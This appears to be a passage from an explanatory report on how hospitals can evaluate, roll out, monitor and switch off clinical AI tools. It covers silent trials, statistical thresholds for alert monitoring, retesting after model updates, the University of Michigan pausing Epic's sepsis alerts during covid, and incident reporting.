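In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. They recommend that hospitals put named people in charge of AI, assess risks and bias, train staff, monitor quality after launch and report safety problems confidentially.

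Before buying a tool, a hospital can ask the supplier for all the information the FDA recommends including in the labelling for clinicians: the intended patients, the required inputs, the source of the data, the results of validation studies, and any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. A supplier that can't provide this information for an exempt tool may not have met the independent-review criterion.

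The hospital then has to test the tool on its own patients, ideally with a silent trial. A small hospital may not have enough cases to learn much. With 3,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 2% of them, it would see 60 cases. If the tool caught 36, its measured sensitivity would be 60%, but the true figure could be from about 47% to 71%. If one patient in ten belonged to a minority group, the hospital would have only about six sepsis cases for checking the tool in that group. It would need to pool its data with similar hospitals.

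Launching on one ward first limits the harm from an unexpected fault and gives staff time to decide who responds to alerts. If the hospital randomises the order in which later wards get the tool, it can also measure the tool's effect. The first ward shouldn't be the one with the most enthusiastic staff, because the tool may do much worse elsewhere.

### Monitoring after launch

To monitor a tool, a hospital needs to log its version, inputs and advice, when the clinician saw the advice, and what they did. Without this log, investigators may be unable to tell a wrong answer from an alert that never appeared, as happened with one of the deaths at Penda Health. A log of overrides alone is hard to interpret. If clinicians reject 30% of the advice in January and 10% in June, the tool may have improved, or clinicians may have stopped checking the advice. Experts need to review a random sample of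 the advice to tell which.

Small changes in performance are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a tool produces 200 alerts a month, of which 60 (30%) are normally correct. If its performance didn't change, the number of correct alerts would fall between about 47 and 73 in about 95% of months. A hospital that investigated every month outside that range would have a 46% chance of at least one needless investigation a year (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46).

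A wider range of 41 to 79 would reduce that chance to about 3%. But if the share of correct alerts dropped from 30% to 20%, a single month's count would fall below the wider range only about half the time. A hospital could take a quick look at the data when a count falls outside the narrow range, and decide whether to keep the tool on when it falls outside the wide one.

Counting correct alerts doesn't reveal the patients the tool missed, so reviewers also need to check a sample of patients without alerts. If they find no missed cases among 300, the true rate of missed cases among patients without alerts could still be about 1%. The methods in the FDA's discussion paper, including repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' review of samples, would help with chat tools, which may produce no alerts to count.

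The hospital should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because the errors can change even when overall accuracy doesn't. If the old and new versions each answer 450 of 500 test cases correctly, the new one could have corrected all 50 old errors and introduced 50 others. Staff who had learned when to distrust the old version would then be looking for the wrong errors. In the United States, a device maker can get the FDA's approval in advance for a plan of future changes and then make them without a new submission, so the hospital's contract should require notice of each update.

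### When to switch a tool off

The University of Michigan has documented one such decision. In April 2020, as patients with covid-19 filled its hospital, the committee that oversaw its clinical AI switched off the alerts from Epic's sepsis model because nurses were receiving too many. Singh and other researchers later compared alerts at 24 American hospitals in the three weeks before and after each admitted its first covid patient. The total number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of inpatients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

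The hospital was using the same model on a different mix of patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because severe covid can cause sepsis. The hospital couldn't wait for a full study to settle this, since every alert took up a nurse's time during an emergency. Michigan could act quickly because it already had a committee with the authority to stop the tool.

Before launching a tool, a hospital should decide what would make it pause the tool, who can order the pause at night or on weekends, and how staff will work without it. Planning for work without the tool is easy to neglect, and the health systems in Wong's later study had come to depend on sepsis alerts too much to switch them off.

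Incident reports can reveal problems too rare for one hospital to find in its own data. American hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. Exempt software isn't a device, so this duty doesn't cover it. Other hospitals may learn about a harmful answer from an exempt tool only if somebody reports it voluntarily.
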